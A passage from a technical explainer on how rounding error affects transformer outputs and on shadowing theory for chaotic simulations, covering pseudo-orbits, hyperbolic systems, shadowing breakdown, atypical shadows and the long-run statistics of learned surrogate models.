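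The two findings are compatible because the ratio can be large even when the output hardly moves. Islam and colleagues divide the change in the final hidden state by the size of the input change, so when the input changes by $10^{-10}$, a rounding error in the output produces an enormous ratio. In their sweeps, the median step changed nothing, and the largest total drift was between about 0.0001 and 0.015. When they averaged 100 slightly noisy runs, the measured stretch in the most sensitive direction settled near 600, close to the 615 predicted from the Jacobian. So rounding adds a floor of noise, and the recursion still holds above it. The noise matters when two tokens are almost tied. Around such a point, about 16% of neighbouring inputs on a grid with a spacing of $10^{-10}$ gave different top tokens.

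Near-ties between the most likely next tokens are bound to occur in a long text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of up to 9%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation was almost zero. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, in the same experiments, output lengths differed by up to 9,000 tokens and the reasoning models' outputs diverged on essentially every problem within about the first 100 tokens.

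Changing the number format alone can change the text a model produces. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran six models on identical hardware in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text. Recomputing only the final logits in 32 bits when the top two were close raised the share of exact matches by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of processor. The benefit disappeared at batch sizes of eight and above, where errors from earlier layers dominate. Programs that fix the order of every operation can remove the differences entirely, but they run more slowly.

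In Jones's loops, the type of motion determines whether a rounding difference grows. When Jones used 64-bit arithmetic and changed only the batch layout, 190 of 192 chaotic loops separated by more than 1% of their size, while 182 of 192 periodic loops stayed together. When Jones held the matrix shapes fixed, all runs agreed to the last bit. In BF16, nearly all loops of both kinds separated within a step or two.

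These results give a fair baseline for judging replacement models, which differs between one token and a long text. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) measures the mismatch from rounding as the length of the error in the final hidden state divided by the length of that state. The same ratio would work for a replacement model's error. Rounding a number to BF16 changes it by at most 0.4%, while a transcoder that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained makes a typical error of about 45% of the normal variation in the MLP's output, at every layer it replaces. So for the next token, runs of the original model that differ only in rounding match each other far more closely than any current replacement matches the original.

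Small rates of disagreement add up over long texts. If two runs had an independent 5% chance of choosing different tokens at each step, more than 99% of texts would diverge by the hundredth token. So a replacement model whose text diverges from the original's after 100 tokens may be doing no worse than the original would on a different processor. But the largest cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues failed to match the original's top next token on about half of their test prompts, and rounding explains almost none of those mismatches.

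## Why can a simulation of a chaotic system be trusted at all?

A simulation of a galaxy or a driven pendulum adds a small rounding error at every step, and if the system is chaotic, these errors grow exponentially. *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* (Hammel, Yorke and Grebogi, 1987) gives an example in which errors double at each step and the computer carries 50 binary digits. After about 50 steps, the computed trajectory is unrelated to the exact one from the same starting point. Yet researchers drew conclusions from numerical studies that often ran for hundreds of thousands of steps.

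The Lorenz equations, a drastically simplified model of convection, are the standard example:

$$\dot x = 10(y-x), \qquad \dot y = 28x - y - xz, \qquad \dot z = xy - \tfrac83 z .$$

Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, solved a chaotic system twice from the same starting point, with error tolerances of $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-9}$. At time 50 the first run was at (2.04, 3.74, 9.95) and the second at (−3.41, −5.38, 17.82), yet plots of the two runs looked the same. At least one run therefore gave the wrong position at time 50, though both seemed to show the correct shape of the motion. Shadowing theory gives one precise sense in which both can be right: each computed trajectory may lie close to an exact one that started from a slightly different point.

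### Pseudo-orbits and shadows

Let $f$ be a map that takes the state of a system to its next state. An exact orbit is a sequence with $x_{n+1}=f(x_n)$ at every step. A $\delta$-pseudo-orbit is a sequence $y_0, y_1, y_2, \dots$ that obeys the map up to an error of at most $\delta$ per step:

$$|y_{n+1}-f(y_n)| \le \delta \quad\text{for every } n .$$

This condition compares each computed point with the exact image of the computed point before it. It doesn't involve the exact orbit from $y_0$ at all, so a trajectory with small rounding errors remains a pseudo-orbit however far it has strayed from that orbit. An exact orbit $\varepsilon$-shadows the pseudo-orbit if

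$$|x_n-y_n| \le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } n ,$$

and $x_0$ need not equal $y_0$. (The letters have nearly the reverse of their roles in the recursion for layers: $\delta$ now bounds the fresh error at one step, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the accumulated gap.)

Shadowing keeps the equations exact and attributes the whole discrepancy to the starting point. Corless prefers to begin with the opposite approach, which keeps the starting point fixed and treats the computed trajectory as the exact solution of a slightly disturbed equation. For the two Lorenz runs, the largest disturbances were about $1.6\times10^{-4}$ and $2.4\times10^{-5}$. This approach takes much less computation to check than shadowing, and it suits a model whose equations already leave out small effects. It suits planetary motion less well, because the law of gravity is better known than the planets' initial positions.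 Hayes and Jackson, in *A Fast Shadowing Algorithm for High Dimensional ODE Systems*, add that a small change to the equations can destroy a special property of the system. For example, a Hamiltonian system, the kind that describes mechanics without friction, may stop being Hamiltonian.

### The proof in one dimension

Suppose that $f$ stretches small distances by a factor of at least $\lambda>1$ everywhere, and that every point close enough to $f(y)$ is the image of some point close to $y$. To build a shadow of a $\delta$-pseudo-orbit $y_0,\dots,y_N$, we start at $y_N$ and work backwards. Working forwards from $y_0$ fails because the map multiplies any discrepancy by at least $\lambda$ at each step.

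1. Set $x_N=y_N$, so that the gap $c_N=|x_N-y_N|$ is zero.
2. Choose $x_{N-1}$ as the point near $y_{N-1}$ that $f$ sends exactly to $x_N$. Choose $x_{N-2}$ in the same way from $x_{N-1}$, and continue back to $x_0$. By construction, this is an exact orbit.
3. Bound the gap at each step. The point $x_{n+1}=f(x_n)$ is at most $c_{n+1}+\delta$ away from $f(y_n)$, since $y_{n+1}$ lies within $\delta$ of $f(y_n)$. The map stretched the gap $c_n$ by at least $\lambda$ to get there, so

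$$c_n \le \frac{c_{n+1}+\delta}{\lambda}.$$

4. Start from $c_N=0$ and apply the inequality repeatedly:

$$c_n \le \delta\left(\frac1\lambda+\frac1{\lambda^2}+\frac1{\lambda^3}+\cdots\right) = \frac{\delta}{\lambda-1}.$$

The bound doesn't depend on $N$, so it holds for a pseudo-orbit of any length, and a limiting argument extends it to infinite ones. An expanding map contracts when run backwards, so the accumulated error shrinks before each new error is added. The same stretching that makes forecasts fail therefore keeps the shadow close. The shadow stays within half of one step's error when $\lambda=3$ and within ten times that error when $\lambda=1.1$, but there is no finite bound when $\lambda=1$.

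For the map $x\mapsto 3x \bmod 1$, which triples a number and drops the whole part, an error of at most $\delta=0.001$ per step gives a shadow within $0.001/2=0.0005$. (Here 0 and 1 count as the same point, which removes the edges.) Suppose a computation starts at 0.2 and comes out exactly 0.001 too high at every step:

| Step | Computed orbit | Exact orbit from 0.2 | Exact orbit from 0.2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
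| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.2005 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.6015 |
| 2 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.8045 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 0.400 | 0.4135 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.2405 |
| 5 | 0.721 | 0.600 | 0.7215 |
| 6 | 0.164 | 0.800 | 0.1645 |

The exact orbit from 0.2 repeats every four steps, and by step 6 the computed orbit is far from it. The exact orbit from 0.2005 is 0.0005 away from the computed orbit at every step, so no smaller bound could hold for all pseudo-orbits of this map.

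The starting point of the shadow depends on errors that the computer had not yet made when it started. If $e_k$ is the signed error at step $k$, the backward sum gives

$$x_0-y_0=\frac{e_1}{3}+\frac{e_2}{9}+\frac{e_3}{27}+\cdots .$$

The first few errors have the largest effect, but the later ones still matter because the map also triples any inaccuracy in $x_0$ at each step. To follow the computed orbit this closely for 100 steps, one would have to specify the shadow's start to about 50 decimal places.

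Few interesting maps stretch distances by a fixed factor everywhere. Chow and Palmer (1990), in *The accuracy of numerically computed orbits of dynamical systems*, replaced that factor with two sums along the computed orbit itself:

$$\sigma=\sup_n\sum_{m=n}^{N}\left|\frac{1}{f'(y_n)\cdots f'(y_m)}\right|, \qquad \tau=\sup_n\left|\sum_{m=n}^{N}\frac{y_{m+1}-f(y_m)}{f'(y_n)\cdots f'(y_m)}\right| .$$

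The second sum, $\tau$, divides each later error by all the stretching between step $n$ and that error, then adds the results. The first sum, $\sigma$, does the same with errors of size 1. If $M$ is the maximum size of the second derivative of $f$ and $2M\sigma\tau<1$, their theorem gives a shadow within $2\tau/(1+\sqrt{1-2M\sigma\tau})$. The term with $M$ accounts for the curvature of the map. When the stretching factor is a constant $\lambda$, $\sigma$ is at most $1/(\lambda-1)$ and $\tau$ is at most $\delta/(\lambda-1)$, as in the simple proof.

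### Hyperbolic systems: solve one part forwards and the other backwards

In more than one dimension, a chaotic system usually stretches some directions and shrinks others, so working backwards would enlarge errors in the shrinking directions. A system is uniformly hyperbolic if its directions split at every point into an expanding set and a contracting set. The map must carry each set at one point onto the corresponding set at the next, the same bounds on the rates of growth and decay must hold at every point, and the angle between the two sets must never approach zero.

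An example is the cat map, $(x,y)\mapsto(2x+y,\;x+y) \bmod 1$. It stretches one fixed direction by 2.618 and shrinks the perpendicular direction to 0.382 of its length. To find a shadow, split every step error $e$ and every correction $c=x-y$ into an expanding part (marked $u$) and a contracting part (marked $s$). Both parts obey the same kind of recursion, but they need opposite boundary conditions:

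$$c^u_n=\frac{c^u_{n+1}+e^u_{n+1}}{2.618}\;\;\text{(backwards from } c^u_N=0), \qquad c^s_{n+1}=0.382\,c^s_n-e^s_{n+1}\;\;\text{(forwards from } c^s_0=0).$$

Each part now runs in the direction in time in which it shrinks. The expanding part is at most $\delta/1.618\approx0.62\,\delta$ and the contracting part at most $\delta/0.618\approx1.62\,\delta$, so the shadow stays within about $1.73\,\delta$ of the computed orbit.

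This construction moves the starting point only along the expanding direction, where a change has the most effect. Hayes and Jackson point out that this is necessary, though it seems backwards. A change along the contracting direction would die out, and the altered orbit would soon rejoin the exact orbit from the original starting point, which is already known to diverge from the computed one.

Anosov in 1967 and Bowen in 1975 proved the general result, the shadowing theorem. In a uniformly hyperbolic system, for every distance $\varepsilon>0$ there is an error size $\delta>0$ such that every $\delta$-pseudo-orbit has an exact orbit that $\varepsilon$-shadows it for all time. *Shadowing in linear skew products* (Tikhomirov, 2014) notes that their proofs also show that the shadowing distance is at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$. For a smooth invertible map on a closed space, this bound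 holds everywhere exactly when the map is structurally stable, meaning that a slight change to the map leaves the overall pattern of its orbits intact.

When the map is nonlinear, the two recursions are only approximately correct. The usual proof treats the whole sequence of corrections as a single unknown and combines the requirements that each step error vanish into one large equation for it. Hyperbolicity guarantees that the linear part of this equation has a bounded inverse. If the step errors are small enough, the remaining nonlinear terms are too small to prevent a solution, and a fixed-point theorem gives the exact orbit.

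### Systems that are not hyperbolic

The systems people simulate are rarely uniformly hyperbolic. Even the one-dimensional logistic map $f(x)=ax(1-x)$ is not. With $a=3.8$, its slope is zero at $x=\tfrac12$, and it shrinks small differences between about 0.37 and 0.63. Its values also never exceed 0.95, so if rounding pushes a computed point above 0.95, the backward construction has no exact point from which to continue.

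Hammel and colleagues showed that shadows can still last a long time. In *Do numerical orbits of chaotic dynamical processes represent true orbits?* they ran this map on a Cray supercomputer for ten million steps from $x=0.4$ and proved that an exact orbit stays within $10^{-8}$ of the computed one throughout. Their method, which *A Shadowing Lemma Approach to Global Error Analysis for Initial Value ODEs* describes as interval arithmetic, computes a sequence of small intervals that are certain to contain both orbits. Chow and Palmer got a comparable result from their two sums on an ordinary PC with about seven digits of precision. Over 426,000 steps from $x=0.3$, their computed orbit stayed within $10^{-5}$ of an exact one, a loss of two digits. Their $\sigma$ was about 376, as large as a map with a constant stretching factor of only 1.0027 would give, so the orbit was shadowable, but not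 by a wide margin.

Hammel and colleagues conjectured a general rule from such computations: with noise $\delta$, one can expect a shadow within $\sqrt\delta$ for about $1/\sqrt\delta$ steps. At $\delta=10^{-14}$, that means a distance of $10^{-7}$ for ten million steps. In the logistic map, the square roots could come from visits near the flat point at $\tfrac12$. By a rough count, an orbit comes within $\sqrt\delta$ of that point about once in $1/\sqrt\delta$ steps. At that distance the slope is about $7.6\sqrt\delta$, so a backward step turns an error of size $\delta$ into one of about $\sqrt\delta/7.6$. Closer visits enlarge the error more but are rarer. Hammel and colleagues found similar behaviour in the Hénon map, a standard two-dimensional example.

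*Revisiting Hammel et al. (1987)* (2016) disputes the logistic result because simulations on a modern computer showed an error greater than $10^{-8}$ in fewer than 100 steps. If that error is the distance from the exact orbit with the same start, it does not contradict the theorem. An error of $10^{-16}$ that doubles at every step passes $10^{-8}$ after 27 steps, and Hammel and colleagues assumed such growth. A counterexample would have to show that no exact orbit from a nearby start stays close to the simulated one.

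### Containment and refinement

Grebogi, Hammel and colleagues (1990) extended rigorous shadowing to the standard map and the driven pendulum, two chaotic systems from mechanics, with a two-part procedure. The first part, refinement, estimates all the step errors in the noisy orbit with a more accurate computation. It then solves for corrections as in the cat map, working backwards along the orbit for the expanding parts and forwards for the contracting parts. The corrected orbit has smaller step errors, and the computer repeats the process until they are about as small as its arithmetic allows. Refinement is much like Newton's method for finding a root, with the entire orbit as the unknown.

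Refinement finds a better approximation, but containment is needed to prove that an exact orbit exists. Containment surrounds each point of the refined orbit with a tiny parallelogram, with one pair of sides along the expanding direction and the other along the contracting direction. The map makes each parallelogram longer and thinner. The proof requires each image to lie right across the next parallelogram, so that the two form a plus sign. A curve that crosses the first parallelogram in the expanding direction then has an image that crosses the second and sticks out at both ends. We cut off the ends, map the remaining piece, and repeat. Any point on the last remaining piece can be traced back through a point in each earlier parallelogram, and these points form an exact orbit. The argument fails where the expanding and contracting directions almost line up, because the parallelogram is then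 no wider than the remaining noise.

Because containment takes a lot of computation, many studies stop after refinement and treat a successful result as strong evidence that a shadow exists. Hayes and Jackson tested the method on an almost hyperbolic system with up to 180 dimensions. With step errors of about $10^{-4}$, the computed orbit should diverge from the exact orbit with the same starting point after about 9 Lyapunov times (one Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of $e\approx2.718$). The shadows lasted about 50 Lyapunov times, so a large number of dimensions does not by itself prevent long shadows.

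The details of the system matter more, as Hayes found for gravity in *Shadowing high-dimensional Hamiltonian systems*. He simulated one star moving among 99 fixed ones, with errors of about $10^{-5}$ per crossing time, the average time a star takes to cross the system. The shadows lasted 14 crossing times on average. Each ended in a glitch, a point beyond which no exact orbit stays close to the simulated one. Glitches came at random with a constant rate, more often during close encounters. When Hayes softened the force at short range, as astronomers often do, the average rose to 218 crossing times with the same step errors. When more stars moved, shadows without softening shortened in inverse proportion to the number of moving stars, while with softening the average seemed to level off near 50 crossing times. Hayes's explanation is that a close encounter abruptly changes the star's path and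 with it the directions in which nearby orbits separate and converge. He concludes that shadowing may be too strict a test for the unsoftened case.

### How close and for how long

Glitches come from directions that expand at some times and contract at others, because neither the forward nor the backward recursion can keep errors small in such a direction all the time. In 1997 Sauer, Grebogi and Yorke derived scaling laws that predict the shadowing distance and time from the finite-time Lyapunov exponent closest to zero.

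Pereira, Pinto and colleagues (2009), in *Periodic orbit analysis at the onset of the unstable dimension variability*, describe the random walk behind these laws. Let $w$ be the logarithm of the shadowing distance divided by $\delta$. At each step $w$ changes by the local exponent, which fluctuates around a mean of size $m$ with a variance $s^2$. In the right direction of time, the mean movement is downwards, towards smaller distances. But fresh noise keeps the distance from falling much below $\delta$, so the walk bounces off a floor at $w=0$. The probability density $P(w)$ settles where the downward drift balances the random spreading:

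$$mP+\frac{s^2}{2}\frac{dP}{dw}=0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(w)\propto e^{-hw}, \qquad h=\frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

The chance that the shadowing distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ at a given moment is therefore about $(\delta/\varepsilon)^h$, and the typical time before it does so grows like

$$T\sim\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}\right)^{h}.$$

These laws hold only up to a constant factor, and individual shadowing times vary widely around the typical one. *Statistics of shadowing time in nonhyperbolic chaotic systems with unstable dimension variability* finds that the distribution of shadowing times follows a power law for short times and is exponential for long ones.

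The exponent $h$ determines how much higher numerical precision lengthens the shadowing time. Kuptsov (2012), in *Violation of hyperbolicity via unstable dimension variability in a chain*, measured the averages needed to calculate $h$ for a ring of coupled oscillators. With strong coupling, the oscillators moved together and the motion was hyperbolic. The Lyapunov exponent nearest zero was −0.499 with a variance of 0.004, so $h$ is about 250 and the predicted shadowing time is extremely long. With weaker coupling, that Lyapunov exponent was 0.00168 with a variance of 0.0455, which gives $h\approx0.07$. For noise of $10^{-16}$ and a tolerance of order 1, the formula then predicts a shadowing time of about 15 steps, and a tenfold improvement in precision lengthens it by only a fifth.

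Tikhomirov's model allows an exact check of the random-walk argument. At each step the map halves or triples one coordinate, depending on a coin flip recorded in the other. The coordinate's logarithm grows by 0.203 per step on average, with a variance of 0.803, so the formula gives $h=0.505$. Tikhomirov's theorem has the same power law, with an exponent $b\approx0.523$ that solves $\tfrac12(2^b+3^{-b})=1$. To shadow a typical pseudo-orbit for $N$ steps within $\varepsilon$, the noise must be smaller than about $\varepsilon/N^{1.91}$. Under the counterpart of the conjecture by Hammel and colleagues, $\varepsilon/N$ would be enough. For a million steps, the noise must therefore be about 300 billion times smaller than $\varepsilon$, rather than a million times smaller. Their conjecture concerned maps of the plane, and Tikhomirov's result indicates that it doesn't carry over to higher dimensions.

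### Letting the clock run unevenly

For differential equations, the direction of motion never expands or contracts on average. Two points a moment apart on the same trajectory stay a moment apart. Timing errors in a simulation therefore add up, and nothing removes them in forward or backward time. For example, if a point moves round a circle at constant speed and a simulation moves it slightly too fast, the computed path is still the correct circle. But no exact motion stays close to the computed point for long, so by the strict definition the simulation has no lasting shadow.

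In *Shadowing in Ordinary Differential Equations*, Koçak, Palmer and Coomes avoid this problem by changing the definition. If the simulation takes steps of duration $h_n$, the exact orbit may take steps of slightly different duration $t_n$, as long as $|t_n-h_n|\le\varepsilon$ and each of its points lies within $\varepsilon$ of the corresponding simulated point. The exact orbit then stays close to the simulated path but may gradually run ahead of the simulation or fall behind it.

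For the Lorenz equations, a shadowing method with a fixed clock could account for only about 10 time units of the simulation. When the same researchers rescaled time, they found shadows ten thousand times longer. The simulation in their review's longest example starts from Lorenz's own initial point (0, 1, 0) and has step errors below $2\times10^{-12}$. An exact orbit stays within $2.562\times10^{-9}$ of it for at least 850,000 time units. At the growth rate of 0.905 per time unit that Corless quotes, an error of that size becomes as large as the coordinates in only about 30 time units, so the shadow lasts more than 25,000 times as long as the forecast.

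### A nearby start, not the given one

Koçak and colleagues quote a textbook's warning that by time 50 a simulated Lorenz solution is "totally wrong" even with very high precision, and that inaccurate runs end in a "chaotic cloud of meaningless results". They agree that the cloud has little to do with the solution from the specified start, but they deny that it is meaningless, because it closely approximates another solution that starts nearby. Both views are right, but they concern different questions. Shadowing does not help someone who wants to know where this particular system will be at time 50.

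Forecasting further ahead requires a more accurate starting state or smaller errors, and even large improvements add little time. *Shadowing the rotating annulus. Part I* (2019) measured how long simulated trajectories stayed close to a set of artificial observations of a fluid experiment. This time fell with the logarithm of the initial distance from the true state, so each tenfold reduction in that distance would extend the time by the same amount.

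Shadowing helps with questions that don't depend on the exact starting point. Hayes compares a shadowed simulation to an experimental observation of an exact solution, with the shadowing distance as the measurement error. If the simulated pendulum swings over the top five times and then reverses, the real equations have a solution that does the same, provided that the shadowing distance is too small to change that description. Koçak and colleagues used this reasoning to turn computations into existence proofs. They took an approximate periodic solution of the Lorenz equations, with a period of 1,100.787 time units, and proved that an exact periodic solution lies within $5.3\times10^{-12}$ of it. Simulating forwards from a rounded starting point could not have tracked that solution for a thousand time units, because the rounding error would have grown too large.

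A shadow can also be close without reflecting the system's typical behaviour. The theorem guarantees that some exact orbit lies near the computed one, but in rare cases that orbit is atypical, with long-run averages that almost no other starting point would produce.

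## When do a simulation's long-run statistics come out wrong?

If a simulated orbit $y_n$ has a shadow $x_n$ within distance $\varepsilon$, the two have nearly the same long-run averages. For any quantity $J$ that changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance,

$$\left|\frac1N\sum_{n} J(y_n)-\frac1N\sum_{n} J(x_n)\right|\le L\,\varepsilon .$$

The simulation therefore gives the right averages if its shadow is typical, meaning that the shadow has the same averages as almost all other orbits. If the shadow is atypical, the inequality still holds, but it keeps the simulation's averages close to the wrong values.

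### An exact orbit with the wrong average

The map $x\mapsto 2x \bmod 1$ doubles a number and drops the integer part. In binary, it moves all digits one place to the left and deletes the one that crosses the binary point. The digits of almost every starting number look like coin flips, so a typical orbit visits equal-length parts of the interval equally often and averages $\tfrac12$.

A computer stores only finitely many digits. With four binary digits, an orbit might run 0.1011, 0.011, 0.11, 0.1, 0, which is 11/16, 3/8, 3/4, 1/2, 0. Double precision, the usual 64-bit format, keeps 53 significant binary digits, so an orbit that starts between $\tfrac12$ and 1 reaches zero after at most 53 steps. Smaller starting numbers take a few steps more. The orbit then stays at zero, so the computed average tends to 0 instead of $\tfrac12$.

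The wrong statistics come from the starting points, not from rounding. A computer can double a binary number and delete its leading digit exactly, so the computed orbit is an exact orbit of the map and its own shadow, at distance zero. But a computer can store only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, and a number drawn at random from the interval has probability zero of being one of these.

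Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, studied the wider family $x\mapsto\beta x \bmod 1$. They calculated the averages that an infinitely long simulation from infinitely many starting points would give, by listing every cycle into which the 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1 eventually fall and weighting each cycle by the share of starting points that lead to it. All even values of $\beta$ fail as 2 does. Odd values give nearly correct averages, with errors about a hundred times the rounding error. For fractional values, the errors in the averages of $x, x^2, \dots, x^{100}$ reached about 2.5% at $\beta=5/4$, 7.5% at $3/2$ and 14% at $4/3$. Someone who did not know the true values would see nothing suspicious in such results.

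The statistics come out wrong because the computed map has too few cycles. At $\beta=3/2$, the true map has cycles of every length from three upwards, while the 32-bit version has only ten cycles, the longest of 11,050 steps. Boghosian and colleagues conclude that higher precision would not help. But they counted all the cycles only for 32-bit numbers, and the problem matters only once an orbit has run long enough to enter a cycle. Corless notes that the longest cycles of another simple map, $x\mapsto 1/x \bmod 1$, grow with the square root of the number of values the computer can store. By that rule, a double-precision orbit could run for about two billion steps before it repeats.

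### Physical measures and orbits that miss them

The correct long-run averages come from the system's physical measure, the distribution that gives the share of time that orbits from almost all starting points spend in each region. A steady, smooth flow may satisfy the equations of a turbulent fluid, but nobody would observe it, because the slightest disturbance destroys it. *On the probability of finding a nonphysical solution through shadowing* (Chandramoorthy and Wang, 2020) calls such solutions nonphysical and gives periodic solutions of the Lorenz equations as an example. On three of these, the average of $z$ was 23.05, 23.19 and 23.37, all within 3% of the 23.67 on a typical solution. But the average of $e^{-z^2/2}$, which depends almost entirely on rare visits to small $z$, was at most $3\times10^{-22}$ on the periodic solutions, sixteen orders of magnitude below the $1.58\times10^{-5}$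 on a typical one.

Chandramoorthy and Wang prove that a simulation's shadow can be an atypical orbit with probability one, even though atypical starting points have probability zero. This is possible because the simulation's errors determine the shadow, so its starting point isn't drawn at random.

Their example uses the tent map on the interval from 0 to 2,

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}2x & x<1\\ 4-2x & x\ge 1,\end{cases}$$

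whose typical orbits spread evenly over the interval. The imperfect simulation is a tilted tent, with its peak at $1+s$ instead of 1:

$$\tilde T(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{2}{1+s}\,x & x<1+s\\[2mm] \dfrac{2}{1-s}\,(2-x) & x\ge 1+s.\end{cases}$$

Typical orbits of the tilted map also spread evenly, so they spend a share $(1+s)/2$ of their time to the left of its peak. The shadow is an exact orbit of $T$ that is left of $T$'s peak, at 1, whenever the simulated orbit is left of the tilted map's peak, so it spends the same share of its time below 1. With $s=0.1$ that share is 55%, compared with 50% for a typical orbit of $T$. The shadow never repeats and looks as chaotic as any other orbit, but its distribution is a fractal, with dense and sparse patches at every scale.

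The error does no harm if the simulation instead enlarges the whole tent by a factor of $1+s$, because the shadow is then the simulated orbit divided by $1+s$, which is typical. Chandramoorthy and Wang then squashed, pinched and bent the tent in other ways and computed shadows over 10 billion steps. The shadows all had fractal distributions. So did the shadows of a one-dimensional map fitted to successive peaks in solutions of the Lorenz equations, when they changed the equations' parameters.

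A simulation's averages can be right even when its shadow is atypical. In the tilted example they are exactly right, because both maps have the even distribution as their physical measure. The shadow's averages are also nearly right, since it stays within $2s$ of the simulated orbit. But having a shadow is not enough to show that a simulation is reliable.

### Small changes in values, large changes in averages

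A system has linear response if a small change of size $s$ in its equations shifts every long-run average roughly in proportion to $s$:

$$\langle J\rangle_s=\langle J\rangle_0+s\,J_1+\text{smaller terms},$$

where $J_1$ is a fixed number for each quantity $J$. Uniformly hyperbolic systems, the ideal class that the shadowing theorem covers, respond in this way to smooth changes. Some real systems outside this class behave as if they belonged to it.

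The "plucked" tent map shows how badly averages can respond when a change is small in one sense only. Chandramoorthy and Wang replace the straight sides of the tent with zigzags. A number $s$ sets how sharply the zigzags bend, and a whole number $n$ sets how fine they are. The slopes alternate between $2/(1-s)$ and $2/(1+s)$ in absolute value, however fine the zigzags become. For $s=0.1$:

| Map | Largest difference from the tent map | Steepness | Share of time below 1 |
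|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Plucked, $n=0$ | 0.05 | 2.22 and 1.82 | 45% |
| Plucked, $n=6$ | 0.0008 | 2.22 and 1.82 | 45% |
| Plucked, $n=30$ | $5\times10^{-11}$ | 2.22 and 1.82 | 45% |

The binary digits explain the last column. Each zigzag makes a digit slightly less likely to repeat the one before it, and $n$ determines how far after the binary point that digit is. Later steps move the biased digits to the front, where they affect which half of the interval the orbit visits. At $n=6$, a plot of the map looks the same as the tent to the eye.

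At $n=30$, every orbit of the plucked map has a shadow in the tent map that stays within $5\times10^{-11}$ of it forever. But like the orbit it follows, that shadow spends 45% of its time below 1, which almost no other orbit of the tent map does. The averages depend on the slopes, which remain about 10% off even as the error in the values shrinks to zero.

### Why the averages usually come out right

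Most people who simulate chaotic systems never meet such cases. For the map $x\mapsto 1/x \bmod 1$, Corless proved that every computed orbit stays close for all time to an exact orbit that starts at most four rounding units away, which is about as strong as a shadowing result can be. The map's computed long-run statistics are also quite good in practice. This is surprising, because a computer has only finitely many numbers, so every computed orbit is periodic, while almost all exact orbits never repeat. Short-term accuracy seems to bring accurate long-run statistics, but nobody can fully explain why, and Corless lists the question as an open problem.

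Corless does offer a partial reason. A model of a real process always leaves out small effects, so it can be useful only if at least some of its averages are insensitive to small disturbances. People have built analogue computers that follow the Lorenz equations tolerably well despite imperfect parts. This explains why the models that people keep using tend to have robust averages, but it doesn't guarantee that a new model will. Corless thinks a simulation would fail only if the system were sensitive to some kinds of small disturbance and not to others, and he has never seen an example.

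Chandramoorthy and Wang are much more pessimistic, concluding that long-run averages from simulations of chaotic systems are not trustworthy in general. Their proofs refute the general guarantee, but they concern one-dimensional maps built for the purpose, and most of their numerical examples change the map by at least 1%, far more than rounding does. They also cite examples by Sauer that are closer to practice, in which double-precision rounding alone significantly changes the long-run distribution. Corless advises solving a problem at several error tolerances and checking that the averages agree. That would catch many failures, but not an error that all the runs share, such as a wrong term in the equations.

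### When no shadow exists

Averages can also go wrong because the simulated orbit has no lasting shadow. This happens when the number of expanding directions varies along an orbit. Suppose a displacement in some direction halves at every step in region A of the state space and triples at every step in region B, and an exact orbit enters A with a displacement of at most 1. After 60 steps in A, its displacement is below $10^{-18}$, and after 33 further steps in B, it is still at most 0.005. A simulation in double precision cannot keep the displacement that small, because rounding keeps disturbing it by about $10^{-16}$. If the simulation leaves A with a displacement of that size, 33 steps in B enlarge it to 0.56, far from any exact orbit with the same history.

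*Shadowing breakdown* of this kind needs no special construction. *Robust route to unshadowability in physical systems* reports that an attractor, the set of states on which a system's motion settles, is necessarily unshadowable if it contains periodic orbits with different numbers of expanding directions. It argues that such attractors should be common in coupled systems. Hayes recalls that Dawson and colleagues raised a similar concern in 1994, that Lyapunov exponents that fluctuate around zero may be common in high-dimensional systems. His own simulations of gravity with a softened force are a counterexample, with long shadows in as many as 150 dimensions.

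A lost shadow matters for the averages if the simulation then spends time where the true system would not go. Sauer proposed a scaling law for the resulting bias, which *Shadowing breakdown and large simulation errors* describes as a relation between the one-step error and the error in the simulated average. The random walk behind the shadowing times suggests what form such a law should take. In that model, the chance that the shadowing distance exceeds $\varepsilon$ at a given moment is about $(\delta/\varepsilon)^h$, where $\delta$ is the one-step error and $h$ depends on the exponent nearest zero. If every moment at a distance of order 1 adds an error of order 1, then

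$$\text{bias}\sim\delta^{\,h}.$$

With $h=0.5$ and $\delta=10^{-16}$, the bias is around $10^{-8}$, which is a hundred million times the rounding error but still harmless for most purposes. For the weakly coupled ring of oscillators that Kuptsov measured, $h$ is about 0.07, and the formula gives a bias of around 8%, up to an unknown constant factor. Ten times more precision would reduce the bias by only 15%. Under strong coupling, where $h$ is very large, this source of bias disappears.

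### Good predictions, wrong long-run behaviour

The one-step errors in these examples come from rounding or a slightly wrong equation. A neural network trained to imitate a dynamical system makes much larger errors, which depend systematically on the state. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) asked when such a substitute, or surrogate, still has the right long-run averages.

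They used neural ODEs, in which a network computes the rate of change of the state and an ordinary numerical solver advances it in time. For the Lorenz equations, they trained on 10,000 points from one orbit, spaced 0.01 time units apart. Let $f$ be the true map over one such interval, $g$ the learned one, and $J_f$ and $J_g$ their Jacobians. The plain loss penalizes only errors in the next state:

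$$\|g(x)-f(x)\|^2 .$$

The second loss also compares the Jacobians, with a constant $\lambda$ that sets their weight (500 for the Lorenz equations):

$$\|g(x)-f(x)\|^2+\lambda\,\|J_g(x)-J_f(x)\|^2 .$$

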